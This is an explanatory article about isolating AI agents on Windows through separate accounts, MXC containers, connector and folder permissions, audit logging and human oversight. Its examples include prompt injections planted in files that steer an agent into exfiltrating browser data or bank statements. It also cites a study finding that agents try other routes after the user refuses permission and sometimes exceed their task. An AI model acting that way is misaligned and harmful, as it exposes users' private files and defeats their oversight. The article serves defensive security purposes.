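Internet access is the most important item. Unlike a new process container, a contained connector has it from the start. Connectors often need it, for example to look up an exchange rate, but it also lets the agent send out anything it can read. In an MXC session, the policy's network rules may limit this access.

The apps available to all users include the tools that come with Windows, but not programs installed only in the user's profile. The standard installer for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, puts the program there, so a coding agent may not have access to the user's editor. On an ordinary standard account, the agent could also download and install programs that don't need administrator rights in its own profile.

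Folders that are open to every account are easy to overlook, because Windows doesn't ask for consent when an agent opens them. Microsoft gives public user profiles as an example. On most PCs this means `C:\Users\Public`, where some programs put files for everyone who uses the machine. Folders that the user has created directly on the C: drive are normally open too. Other drives may be more of a problem:

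- A second internal drive normally lets every logged-on account read and change its files, unless somebody has tightened the permissions. Many people keep photos and backups on such a drive.
- USB sticks and external drives often use the exFAT format, which has no ACLs, so Windows can't tell one account from another when it opens a file there.

If a user backs up Documents to an external drive, the agent may be able to read the copies even though the ACLs on the user's profile protect the originals. The simplest remedy is to unplug the drive before the agent starts.

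Developers have a similar problem with programs that accept connections from the same PC. A test database, for example, often accepts local connections without a password because its owner assumes that nobody else can connect. Giving an agent its own account and session doesn't block these connections. An agent on an ordinary account could read the whole database unless a firewall rule blocks the connection or the database requires a password.

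### How privileged the agent's account is

The examples above assume that the agent has a standard account, which Holmwood could not confirm for MXC in June 2026. A Windows component in the file `IsoSessionApp.dll`, not MXC's code, sets the account's rights, and Microsoft had not yet released that component.

Microsoft's October 2025 announcement calls the agent account "a separate standard account", and its Windows security book uses the same phrase. The statement about folders open to all authenticated users is also consistent with an ordinary account. But Microsoft's support page says that later Windows releases will add stricter rules for agent accounts. It doesn't specify those rules, so an agent account on a current build may have fewer rights than one from 2025.

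MXC may use the same type of account, since the two designs are so alike, but this is a guess. Antipov's report on the October release confirms that the agent gets a separate account but gives no details of the account's groups or rights. No published test seems to have answered the question.

An ordinary standard account can't install drivers, change other people's files or turn off the antivirus program. It can shut down the PC, change the time zone and open all the shared folders and drives described above. A more restricted account might be unable to open those folders.

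A developer with a suitable build can run `whoami /all` inside an agent session to see the account's SID, groups and privileges. If the groups include Authenticated Users, the agent can probably open anything Windows makes available to all logged-on users. If they include Administrators, there is a serious fault. The check is worth repeating after major Windows updates, because Microsoft can change the account's rights without changing MXC.

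Microsoft's support page also sets out the principle that only the person an agent works for should have special access to it, and that administrators and the system itself should not. Windows doesn't ordinarily meet this aim, because an administrator can take control of any account's files. If a teenager uses an agent on a family PC that a parent administers, the parent can presumably open whatever the agent has saved. Microsoft has not explained how it would prevent this.

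### Local accounts and Entra identities

Windows can identify an agent's account in two ways. It can create a local identity on a single PC, whose security identifier (SID) other machines don't recognize. Or it can use a cloud identity from Microsoft Entra, the service in which many companies keep their employees' work accounts. A company that runs the same agent on fifty PCs would have fifty unrelated accounts with local identities, but could use one Entra identity for the agent on all of them.

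The separation works the same way with either type of identity. The agent has its own session and an account separate from the user's, and Windows checks ACLs before opening a file. An Entra identity mainly helps a company recognise the agent in its records and manage it alongside its employees' accounts.

The June code already had a code path for Entra, which uses variants of two of the calls described above, `AddUserAsync2` and `StartSessionAsync2`. The app supplies the agent's name in Entra, which looks like an email address, and a short-lived token that proves the agent's identity. MXC passes the token to Windows without storing it, and replaces it with the word "redacted" when printing the agent's details for debugging. The redaction prevents a common accident, in which a developer shares a log file that contains a working login.

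Entra also has a special type of user account for agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, the account has no password, and restrictions on interactive sign-in keep anyone from using it like a standard user account. Only the agent's separate Entra identity can obtain tokens for the account. Such accounts would suit session isolation well because they have no password to steal or guess, but no published source says that MXC's Entra path uses them.

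Entra support has taken longer than Microsoft first suggested. In October 2025 Microsoft described support for Entra and personal Microsoft accounts as "coming soon". In a June 2026 post it said Windows assigns either a local or an Entra identity, which implied that both were ready. But when MXC became generally available in October 2026, *Microsoft Execution Containers* said Windows would "soon" use Entra to help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Until then, local accounts are the safer assumption for developers.

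## Turning the workspace on and granting apps, connectors and folders

A new agent account can open only what Windows opens to every account, so somebody has to give it whatever else the task needs. For the 2025 agent workspace, this takes four steps:

1. An administrator turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features".
2. The administrator decides which apps agents can open, mostly by choosing how to install them.
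3. The user approves the connectors that an agent may run.
4. The user decides whether the agent may open their personal folders.

The first two steps affect every agent on the PC, while the user repeats the last two for each agent. With MXC, the developer instead writes the permitted folders into a policy, and the user may never see a settings page.

### Turning the setting on

The setting is under Settings > System > AI components > Experimental agentic features. According to Microsoft's support page, it is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on. Turning it on allows Windows to create agent accounts and workspaces when an app such as Copilot needs them, but doesn't install or start an agent.

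Microsoft has changed the menus at least once. In the October 2025 announcement, the setting was one level deeper, under an "Agent tools" heading that had disappeared from the support page by December. Microsoft's documentation for connector developers puts a related setting under System > Advanced > AI components, so the whole group may have moved again. No published guide seems to confirm the path on a build from late 2026. Searching for "agentic" in Settings is probably quicker than trying each path. If nothing comes up, the PC may not have the preview.

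Once the setting is on, it applies to everyone who uses the PC, including other administrators and people with standard accounts. If a parent turns it on to try an agent, a teenager who shares the PC can use agents too, and presumably can't turn the setting off, since that also requires an administrator. In the first preview, the same switch also gave agents access to personal folders, so one administrator's choice could have exposed the documents of anyone on the PC who then ran an agent.

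Windows won't sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, so a laptop's battery may run down overnight. Microsoft's workaround is to close the conversation or quit Copilot.

### Controls for organisations

A company may not want to leave these choices to whoever has administrator rights on each PC. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced controls that would work through Group Policy, the long-standing Windows system for managing company PCs, and through configuration service providers (CSPs), the parts of Windows that receive settings from a service such as Intune. In April 2026, Microsoft's policy reference listed four that apply to workspaces and connectors:

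| Policy | Value 0 (default) | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DisableAgentWorkspaces` | User in control | Force enable | Force disable |
| `DisableAgentConnectors` | User in control | Force enable | Force disable |
| `DisableRemoteAgentConnectors` | User in control | Force enable | Force disable |
| `AgentConnectorMinimumPolicy` | User in control | Restricted | Bypass |

The first three names are easy to misread. Setting `DisableAgentWorkspaces` to 1 forces workspaces on, and setting it to 2 turns them off. An administrator might expect 1 to disable workspaces, because 1 turns off the feature in similar policies such as `DisableClickToDo` and `DisableCocreator`.

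Remote connectors presumably run on another computer, where Windows on the user's PC can't contain them. A company might therefore block them even if it allows local connectors.

The reference doesn't explain "Restricted" and "Bypass", but they seem to match two security policies Microsoft described in November 2025. The default policy admits only connectors that meet Microsoft's requirements for packaging, signing and containment. The bypass policy relaxes those checks so that developers can test unfinished connectors. Microsoft suggested that a company might allow more permissive rules on developers' machines and keep the default elsewhere.

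All four policies apply to a whole device, not individual users. In April they worked only on Insider Preview builds of the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions. Many small firms use Windows Pro, which doesn't support them. A small firm can still keep the workspace off by not giving employees administrator rights, since a standard user can't turn it on.

Microsoft's newer controls are mostly for other agents and for MXC. Microsoft (2026) described a software compliance policy for Intune, in public preview, that marks a PC as noncompliant if it runs an agent the employer has forbidden. The employer can then block the PC from company email and files until the employee removes the agent. Administrators identify forbidden software by its MSI product code, an ID used by one common type of Windows installer, so the policy may not detect agents that use a different installer.

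According to the same post, from 17 November 2026, Intune was "rolling out" policies to control which files and network destinations supported agents can reach from MXC containers. Nair had described these policies as a private preview, so a company may not have them yet. A day after the post, Jeroen Burgerhout, who writes about Intune, noted in *Microsoft Ignite 2026: the Intune bits of the Book of News* that almost everything he had read about was still in preview. He advised against putting private previews in a rollout plan.

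### Choosing the agent's apps

An agent can open any app that is available to all users, so Microsoft suggests limiting its access by installing apps for specific users or just for agents.

Many installers can install a program either for everyone or only for the current user. Installing it for everyone normally puts it in `C:\Program Files`, where every account can run it. Installing it for the current user normally puts it in that user's profile, which the agent's account can't open. To hide a program from the agent when it is already installed for everyone, the user usually has to uninstall it and reinstall it for themselves only. Other people who share the PC then lose the program too, and some installers don't offer the choice.

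Installing a program for only one user is most useful when the program has its own access to something private. Suppose a small business has an accounting program that stores its database password in `C:\ProgramData`, where programs often keep settings for all users. An agent that opened the program could see the company's accounts without the owner's Windows login. If the owner reinstalls the program for one user and it keeps its settings in that user's profile, the agent can't start it or read the password.

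Hiding a photo viewer from the agent achieves little, because the viewer doesn't give it any photos it couldn't already open. Hiding apps is also a poor way to prevent a particular kind of action. For example, an agent without a PDF editor may still be able to change a PDF with a script, using tools that come with Windows or that it downloads.

Sometimes the agent needs a program that is installed only in the user's profile. Installing it for all users makes it available to the agent, but also to every other agent. Installing it for just one agent would be better, but Microsoft's support page doesn't explain how. If Windows creates a new account for each conversation, a program installed that way also wouldn't carry over to the next one.

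### Approving connectors

Thurrott's *New Windows 11 Insider Build Brings File Explorer and Settings Connectors* describes two agent connectors that Microsoft released to Insiders with Copilot+ PCs in build 26220.7344. The File Explorer connector retrieves local files. The Settings connector changes Windows settings when the user asks in ordinary language.

Windows keeps a list of connectors called the on-device registry, which has a different purpose from the registry that stores settings. Developers add their connectors to the list, and agents use it to find them. Microsoft has built a proxy into this system between the agent and the connector. The proxy helps Windows get the user's consent, record what happens and enforce containment, so Windows doesn't have to rely on each agent to do these things properly.

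In the builds that Microsoft documented in December 2025, Windows asks for permission before letting an agent run a connector. The user can also enable connectors for a particular agent under System > AI components > Agents.

Windows can run a connector in a contained environment only if it has the right kind of package. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, all connectors that come with Windows run contained, as do those that developers register with an MSIX package. MSIX is a Windows package format that gives an app an identity Windows can recognise. Developers can also use a package "with external location", which gives this identity to a program whose files are stored elsewhere.

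The connector must also be an `.exe` program, and its developer must supply a manifest, a file that lists the connector's name, version, author, description and tools. Many MCP servers are Python or JavaScript scripts, so their developers have more work to do before Windows can contain the servers.

MCP bundles can't run contained. A bundle is a single `.mcpb` file that contains a connector and what it needs to run. Bundles are convenient to share, but they lack an MSIX identity, so Windows treats them as unpackaged apps.

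### What "Reduce protections" gives up

Bundles and other unpackaged connectors don't meet the default security policy, so developers have to turn on "Reduce protections for agent connectors" to test them. Microsoft warns that this setting gives connectors more access and privileges and may expose the PC to additional threats.

An unpackaged connector runs in the user's session. If it runs there as an ordinary program, it has all of the user's access and can open personal folders without requesting permission. Packaged connectors stay contained even when the setting is on.

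A single uncontained connector can undo much of the protection the workspace provides. Suppose an agent in a workspace uses a connector that can read any file the user can read, and an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to collect the user's browser data. Windows would stop the agent from opening that data directly, but the agent can request it through the connector, which can open the file under the user's account and return the contents.

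The setting is therefore best used on a test PC with no private files or logins. Anyone who turns it on elsewhere to try one bundle should turn it off afterwards.

### Granting the six known folders

Windows Latest (2025) reported on 18 November 2025 that, in the first preview, turning on the main setting also gave agents read and write access to the known folders. Someone who turned the feature on only to see what an agent could do would also have given it access to their documents.

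Microsoft replaced this with separate consent for each agent, starting with preview build 26100.7344. On 17 December, Windows Latest reported that Microsoft had updated its support page after the site asked for a statement.

Each agent now has its own page under System > AI components > Agents, with a "Files" section that offers three choices:

- "Allow always" lets the agent open the folders whenever it needs to.
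- "Ask every time" makes Windows ask the user when the agent needs access.
- "Never allow" makes Windows refuse.

"Ask every time" is the best choice for most people who want an agent to work with their files. With "Allow always", a planted instruction can cause the agent to open the folders while the user is away from the PC. "Never allow" is better for an agent that doesn't need personal files or can work on copies somewhere else.

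The option the user chooses applies to all six folders together. Microsoft describes the access as read and write and doesn't mention a read-only option.

The permission still works if the user has moved the folders. OneDrive's backup feature, which many people use, moves Desktop, Documents and Pictures into a folder that OneDrive copies to the cloud. If an agent deletes a file there, the deletion normally spreads to the user's other devices. OneDrive keeps deleted files in a recycle bin for a while, so the user has some time to notice.

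There is no sign that Microsoft has since let users choose among the six folders in the agent workspace. According to its developer documentation, however, connector developers must declare the specific known folders they want, and Windows asks the user about the resource a connector has declared. It is unclear how this fits with the single choice on the agent's page, so it is safest to assume that agreeing opens all six.

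MXC policies offer finer control, but developers and administrators set them. Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced a settings page where home users can choose which folders an MXC agent can access.

Millward reports that MXC agents will be able to explain when missing permissions prevent them from finishing a task, and in some cases ask the user or an administrator to act. But an agent that has followed a planted instruction could also give a convincing reason for needing more access. Before agreeing, the user should check which folder the agent is requesting and whether the original task needs it.

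### One permission, two connectors

The host app is the app the user talks to, such as Copilot. It passes the user's requests to one or more connectors. When a connector requests access to personal files and the user agrees, Windows grants the permission to the host app, and every other connector the host uses gets the same access.

For example, suppose an assistant app uses both the File Explorer connector and the Settings connector:

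1. The user asks the assistant to find an insurance letter. The assistant calls the File Explorer connector, which can't open the user's folders, so Windows asks for permission.
2. The user agrees, because the connector obviously needs files to find a letter. It searches the folders and finds the letter.
3. In the same session, the user asks for larger text on the screen, and the assistant calls the Settings connector.
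4. The Settings connector can now open the insurance letter and the other files covered by the permission. It doesn't need any of them to change the text size, but Windows has no reason to ask again.

The risk is small with these two connectors because Microsoft made both. It would be greater if the second connector came from an unknown developer and looked up exchange rates. Contained connectors can use the internet, so this one could upload the user's documents, and its developer would not have needed to declare that it uses files. The connector could also leak the documents by accident, for example because of a bug.

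Microsoft's documentation doesn't give a reason for this design, but asking users about each connector separately would also have drawbacks. Users know the assistant they are talking to but may never have heard of its connectors. If Windows asked about every one, many people would probably start agreeing without reading.

Before agreeing, the user therefore has to consider every connector the host app uses. Enabling only the ones the agent needs helps. The user can also keep one host app for work with personal files and another for connectors they trust less, because permission for one agent doesn't automatically apply to others.

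### Why a permission spreads to subfolders

When Windows shares a folder with an agent, the new entry in the folder's ACL can also apply to everything inside the folder, which is called inheritance. Suppose a user named Ana has these files:

```
C:\Users\Ana\Documents
├── Receipts
│   ├── hotel.pdf
│   └── train.pdf
├── Tax
│   └── return-2025.pdf
└── house-sale.docx
```

If Windows shares only `Receipts`, the agent can open `hotel.pdf` and `train.pdf`. It can't open the tax return or the house sale document because their ACLs have no entry for the agent. The agent doesn't normally need permission for `Documents` to reach `Receipts` if it has the full path.

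If Windows shares `Documents`, the agent can open all four files. New files normally inherit the permission too. If Ana saves a medical letter there next month and the permission is still in place, the agent can read it without anyone making a new decision to share it.

Ana could turn off inheritance for the `Tax` folder, which would stop the permission entry on `Documents` from applying to the tax return. But this setting is hard to find, and a mistake could lock out her own programs. Sharing a subfolder of `Documents` instead of the whole folder is simpler and safer.

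Sharing a folder higher in the directory tree gives an agent access to more files, because subfolders inherit the permission. Holmwood found a comment in the June 2026 code for MXC's session isolation that called the effect of this inheritance "catastrophic" for a few top-level folders, including whole drives and the folder that contains every user's profile.

Microsoft had added a filter to MXC as an emergency measure. It removes requests for whole drives, the Windows folder, the main folder for user profiles, the program folders and `ProgramData` before they reach the part of Windows that shares folders. According to the comment, Microsoft should fix the problem properly in Windows itself and could then delete the filter. Windows is the better place for a fix because it creates the permissions and could offer a narrower kind that doesn't automatically cover every subfolder.

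The filter drops these requests silently, so a developer whose app asks for a whole drive may think the request succeeded until the agent can't open a file. The filter also doesn't stop an app that needs a few receipts from asking for all of `Documents`, so the developer has to keep the request narrow.

It seems unclear from published accounts of the October release whether Windows now has the proper fix. Developers should still request the lowest-level folder that contains what the agent needs.

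### Sorting receipts with six folders or one

Suppose a self-employed person wants an agent to enter 60 receipts into a new spreadsheet for their tax return. The Documents folder contains 45 of the receipts, and Downloads contains the other 15. Their six known folders contain 21,000 files, including 140 sensitive ones such as bank statements, medical letters and passport scans.

The user can give the agent the known folders, or make copies of the receipts and put them in one separate folder:

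| Invented figures | All six known folders | One folder of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal files the agent can open | 21,000 | 60 |
| Sensitive files among them | 140 | 0 |
| Original files the agent can change or delete | 21,000 | 0 |
| Time the user spends preparing | None | 10 minutes |

With access to the known folders, the agent can open 350 files for every receipt it needs. If it deletes receipts that it mistakes for duplicates, the user loses the originals, unless the agent was working on copies, which the user can make again.

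The difference is just as large if one of the receipts contains planted text telling the agent to upload bank statements. With access to the known folders, the agent can find the statements and send them, but the folder of copies doesn't contain any. The agent could still upload the 60 receipts, which may show the user's address and part of a card number.

To do this in the agent workspace, the user can set the agent's file access to "Never allow" and put the copies in `C:\Users\Public\Documents\Receipts`. Other people and agents on the PC can open public folders, so the user should delete the copies afterwards. Stricter rules for agent accounts may eventually block this method, so the user may want to test first whether the agent can open one receipt and save a spreadsheet there.

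The user should copy the receipts rather than move them. A copy gets its permissions from the new folder, but a file moved within the same drive can keep its old permissions, which may prevent the agent from opening it. Copying also leaves the originals in place.

An app that uses MXC can avoid the public folder. Its developer can let the user pick a folder inside their own profile and include only that folder in the policy. If the receipts are already in one folder, the user may not need to copy them. The policy can make that folder read-only, so the agent can't change or delete the original receipts, and let it write the spreadsheet to a second folder.

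Neither method works well if the user doesn't know where the receipts are and wants the agent to find them. Searching File Explorer for words such as "receipt" and "invoice" may find most of them, but it could miss a photo called `IMG_4032.jpg`. An agent that looks inside every image might find that photo, but it would need access to thousands of pictures unrelated to the tax return.

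## Watching, interrupting and auditing the agent

An agent that works on the user's own desktop gets in the way, because it moves the pointer and opens windows over whatever the user is doing. But it is easy to supervise. If it drags a folder of contracts to the Recycle Bin, the user can see this and grab the mouse. An agent in a separate session doesn't disturb the user, but the user can't see what it does unless Windows or the agent's app provides a view into that session. Without that view, someone has to work out afterwards what the agent did.

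### What the user can see while the agent works

Copilot Actions is the best-documented example of a live view. In October 2025, Microsoft promised that users would be able to authorise, monitor and take over an agent's actions in the workspace. According to Microsoft, the version released to Windows Insiders a month later let them check the agent's progress, review its past actions and take over the task at any time.

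To take over a task that involves clicking on apps, the user must be able to see the agent's desktop. Microsoft's posts don't explain whether the agent pauses when the user steps in. They also don't explain whether Windows or the agent compiles the list of actions. If the agent does, the list can repeat the agent's mistakes.

Microsoft wrote only that Copilot Actions "may" ask for approval before a sensitive action or important decision, and it doesn't seem to have published a list of the actions that trigger a request. The consent prompt for personal folders is separate and comes from Windows.

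To stop the agent altogether, the user could close the conversation or quit Copilot from the icon near the clock. Stopping it doesn't undo anything, so files the agent has already moved stay where it put them.

Microsoft also added agents to the taskbar, a more convenient place to check on long tasks. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025 Windows at the frontier of work* (2025) announced a preview in which users could start an agent there and follow its progress. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 brings AI agents integration to the Taskbar* describes a green tick badge for a finished task and a yellow alert badge when the agent needs an answer. The tick only means that the agent has stopped working, so the user still has to check the result.

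The feature first reached Insiders in December 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7522* (2025) introduced it with one agent, Researcher, which writes reports inside Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 17 April 2026, Microsoft put it in a Release Preview build, normally the last stage before general release, and added support for agents from other companies, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 taskbar agents* (2026). Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* reported that it was off by default.

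Pureinfotech's earlier article described taskbar agents as running in a secure workspace, but Researcher doesn't need one to write a report. There seems to be no published example of the taskbar showing an agent at work in an agent workspace. Copilot Actions has probably ended along with Copilot Labs, so the live view that Insiders tested may no longer be available.

### When the session has no visible desktop

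MXC's session isolation may still lack a desktop that the user can see. If so, the user could not watch the agent work on screen or take over the mouse.

The user can still see some of the work indirectly. The app that started the agent receives the text that the agent's programs print, so it can display commands and error messages as they arrive. The user can open a shared folder and watch files change. An administrator can use Task Manager to see which programs are running under the agent's account and how much memory they use.

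MXC offers cruder ways to interrupt the agent than Copilot Actions does. The app can stop the session, or a time limit can end the command, but nobody can correct one wrong click and let the agent carry on. MXC doesn't seem to give the user a stop button, so developers should include a clear one in their apps.

This matters little for a coding agent, whose work is mostly text. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined how 17 developers oversee such agents. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, so they could review the result afterwards instead of monitoring the agent live. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so other workplaces may differ.

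An agent that enters invoices into an old accounting program is harder to follow when nobody else can see its desktop. The agent could send screenshots to the app, but a hijacked agent could send misleading ones. Without an independent view of the desktop, it is safer to have the agent prepare the entries in a spreadsheet for a person to check before they go into the accounts.

### One deletion in the Windows security log

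Windows can record which account opened, changed or deleted a file. If the agent runs under the user's account, Windows records its actions as the user's. If the agent has a separate account, the record shows whether the agent or the user was responsible.

Windows doesn't normally record file deletions, so an administrator has to prepare for them in advance:

1. Turn on auditing for the file system. In a command window with administrator rights on an English-language PC, the command is `auditpol /set /subcategory:"File System" /success:enable`.
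2. Choose what to record in the folder. Under Properties > Security > Advanced > Auditing, the administrator adds an entry for "Everyone" and selects the two advanced permissions for deletion. This entry works much like one in an ACL, but it tells Windows what to record instead of what to allow.

Both steps are necessary. The first alone records nothing about an ordinary folder, because no entry there asks for it.

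Suppose that Ana has done this for her Downloads folder, and that an agent opens File Explorer and permanently deletes a scanned contract. Windows adds event 4663, which means that a program used a particular kind of access to a file. The main fields would look like this, with invented names and numbers:

| Field in event 4663 | Agent using Ana's account | Agent using its own account |
|---|---|---|
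| Account name | Ana | Agent-01 |
| Security ID | Ana's SID | The agent's SID |
| Logon ID | 0x4A21C | 0x9F037 |
| Object name | `C:\Users\Ana\Downloads\contract.pdf` | `C:\Users\Ana\Downloads\contract.pdf` |
| Process name | `C:\Windows\explorer.exe` | `C:\Windows\explorer.exe` |
| Accesses | DELETE | DELETE |

If the agent uses Ana's account, an investigator can't tell its deletion from one of hers by looking at the event, because both use File Explorer. They could more easily identify a coding agent that deletes files through a program Ana never uses, because the process name would be different. If the agent has a separate account, the account name identifies it. The investigator can also search for the same logon ID to find other events from that session.

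Event 4663 also appears when somebody renames or moves a file, because those actions also require delete permission. After a real deletion, Windows normally logs event 4660 as well. That event doesn't contain the file's name, so the investigator has to match its handle ID, a temporary number for the open file, with the one in event 4663. If the agent uses the Recycle Bin instead, the file normally goes into the agent account's bin rather than Ana's.

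The log has some gaps even when auditing is on:

- If an agent uses a connector that runs under Ana's account, Windows records the connector's actions as Ana's.
- If Ana takes over the agent's desktop and deletes a file there, Windows presumably records it as the agent's deletion.
- MXC's process isolation uses Ana's account, and event 4663 has no field for a container's SID.
- If the agent deletes a message on a website, the Windows file log contains nothing about it. Only the website's own records could help.

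If MXC deletes an agent's temporary account after each job, the log still contains the old name and SID, but Windows can no longer match the SID to an account. The app's developer should record which agent and task used each account. Keeping the agent's conversation also helps, because the security log can show that the agent deleted the contract but not why.

### Microsoft's aims and what it has delivered

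Microsoft has set out goals for supervising agents on Windows. Some describe features that Insiders have used, while others are still only principles.

| Microsoft's aim | What Microsoft has documented |
|---|---|
| People can tell an agent's actions from a user's | Delivered where the agent has its own account; less complete elsewhere |
| Windows can verify an agent's actions with a tamper-evident log | No description of such a log; ordinary event logs are available |
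| Users approve every request for their data | Partly delivered, through prompts for personal folders and connectors |
| Users can review and approve plans, and approve actions | Copilot Actions "may" ask before sensitive steps |

Telling agents and users apart is the aim closest to being met. At Ignite 2025, Microsoft said administrators would be able to observe agent accounts with the event log tools they already know. For coding agents that run in the user's session, Microsoft says Windows can tag the programs an agent starts, but it doesn't explain where an administrator would see those tags.

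VentureBeat's *Microsoft remakes Windows for an era of autonomous AI agents* reported that the workspace keeps detailed audit logs, and quoted Davuluri, the head of Windows, as wanting agents' sessions to have "transparency and auditability". Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the format of a dedicated log or explained how anyone could detect later changes to it, as a tamper-evident log would allow.

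A standard account can't read or clear the ordinary Windows security log, so an agent with such an account can't erase evidence of its actions there. An administrator can clear the log, but Windows then records who did so. An attacker who gained administrator rights could do more damage, so companies often copy events to another machine as they happen.

Microsoft is further from its stated aims on user approval. It wants users to approve all requests for their data, but an agent can open without asking any folders shared with every account and known folders set to "Allow always". Microsoft also wants users to be able to approve a plan before the agent carries it out, but it doesn't mention a step for that in its posts about Copilot Actions.

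### Entra and Agent 365

A company with thousands of PCs can't read each machine's log separately, so Microsoft combines Entra identities with Agent 365, a service for managing and monitoring a company's agents.

Agent 365 launched in May 2026, and by 17 November organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it, according to Microsoft (2026). For agents on some cloud platforms, it can show what somebody asked the agent to do, which tools the agent used and whether it succeeded. It may not record the same details for an agent on a PC.

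Support for local agents came later. When MXC became generally available in October, *Microsoft Execution Containers* still described Entra attribution and Agent 365's control of MXC containers as coming "soon". At Ignite in November, Microsoft announced tools to find local agents, investigate threats and restrict a risky agent without blocking the employee it works for. In *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, Noureen (2026) expected companies to need new governance processes and stronger identity management to support such agents.

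It is unclear how much of this monitoring had reached customers by the end of 2026. The related feature that rates each agent's risk was in preview. A company that needs a dependable record now should use separate local accounts and Windows auditing, and treat Agent 365 as a supplement.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

A live view helps only if people notice the problems it shows. No published study seems to have tested whether they do with the Windows agent workspace, but researchers have studied similar systems.

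*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, an experimental computer-use agent from Microsoft Research. Magentic-UI has much the same controls as Microsoft described for Copilot Actions: a live view, a list of actions, requests for approval and a way to take over. It also keeps screenshots and lets the user edit the plan.

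In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got these results:

- They failed 1 of 9 attempts to put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart.
- They failed 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site.
- They failed 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

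The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the failure rate is a poor guide to everyday use. But the participants still missed mistakes, even though they already knew about agents and had every control available. In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

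The researchers then tested different ways of presenting the agent's work. People found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of its steps, perhaps because a sensible process made a wrong answer look right. A summary that compared the result with the task's requirements worked best. In the third study, a new interface based on these findings helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. With only 12 participants, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone undetected, but the increase in misplaced confidence is worrying.

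*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people who oversaw agents writing code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. A user's activity is therefore weak evidence of good supervision.

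Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested manipulative interface designs, such as terms hidden where people are likely to miss them. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they also noticed the manipulation less, because they concentrated on the agent, and they found it tiring to follow its written plan and its clicks at the same time. A user writing a report while the agent works in another session would have even less attention to spare.

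### What repeated prompts do to people

If the agent stops to ask for approval, the user doesn't have to watch it constantly. But if it asks too often, people begin to approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

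Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own projects. Both are reasons to be careful with the exact figures. But real users could do much better than an 86% failure rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

Smaller studies suggest that the habit is common outside the experiment. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their usual behaviour. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example,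 a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do to the user's files.

Developers may not be typical of the people who would use an agent to organise photos or book a trip. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

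One group approved or rejected every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had flagged, and a third set its own rules in advance:

| How people gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Approve actions flagged by a model | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set rules first, then approve where a rule says "ask" | 10.9 | 40% |

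The third group did worst mainly because people avoided firm rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan's result suggests that how well the "Ask every time" setting for files in Windows protects people depends on how well they answer its prompts.

Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might have found helpful. In the first group, 35% let the agent read their bank transactions, which is harder to justify, although nobody's real account was involved.

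### Keeping approvals for a few actions

Designers can respond to these findings by asking users for approval less often. The operating system can allow routine work inside a container and block most actions outside it, so the user decides only on actions with serious consequences, such as sending a file, spending money or permanently deleting something.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users evidently do push back when asked about the work as a whole. This doesn't prove that reviewing plans would help them catch more attacks, since they may reject a safe plan because they want the code written differently.

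Yan's results suggest that showing users fewer prompts may help less than expected. The AI model reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and still showed users all seven unrequested actions, but these users blocked slightly fewer of those actions than people who saw every prompt. A session of about 11 minutes may have been too short for fatigue to matter much. Reducing hundreds of prompts a day to three could have a larger effect, but this study can't show whether it would.

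Something also has to decide which actions are important enough to ask about. Yan tested an AI model that sorted tools by their consequences, and found that a rule against one kind of action would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Fixed limits are more dependable where they apply. For example, an MXC policy can deny all outgoing connections without judging whether a particular upload is suspicious.

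Fixed limits also hold when the agent keeps trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a user refuses permission. If the user refuses one upload but the container still allows internet access, the agent may upload to a different site. The study also found that agents sometimes did more than they were asked while staying inside the folder they were allowed to use. A container or an occasional prompt might not catch that.

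The remaining prompts should therefore describe what the action will do. "Permanently delete 12 files from Receipts" is easier to judge than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action.

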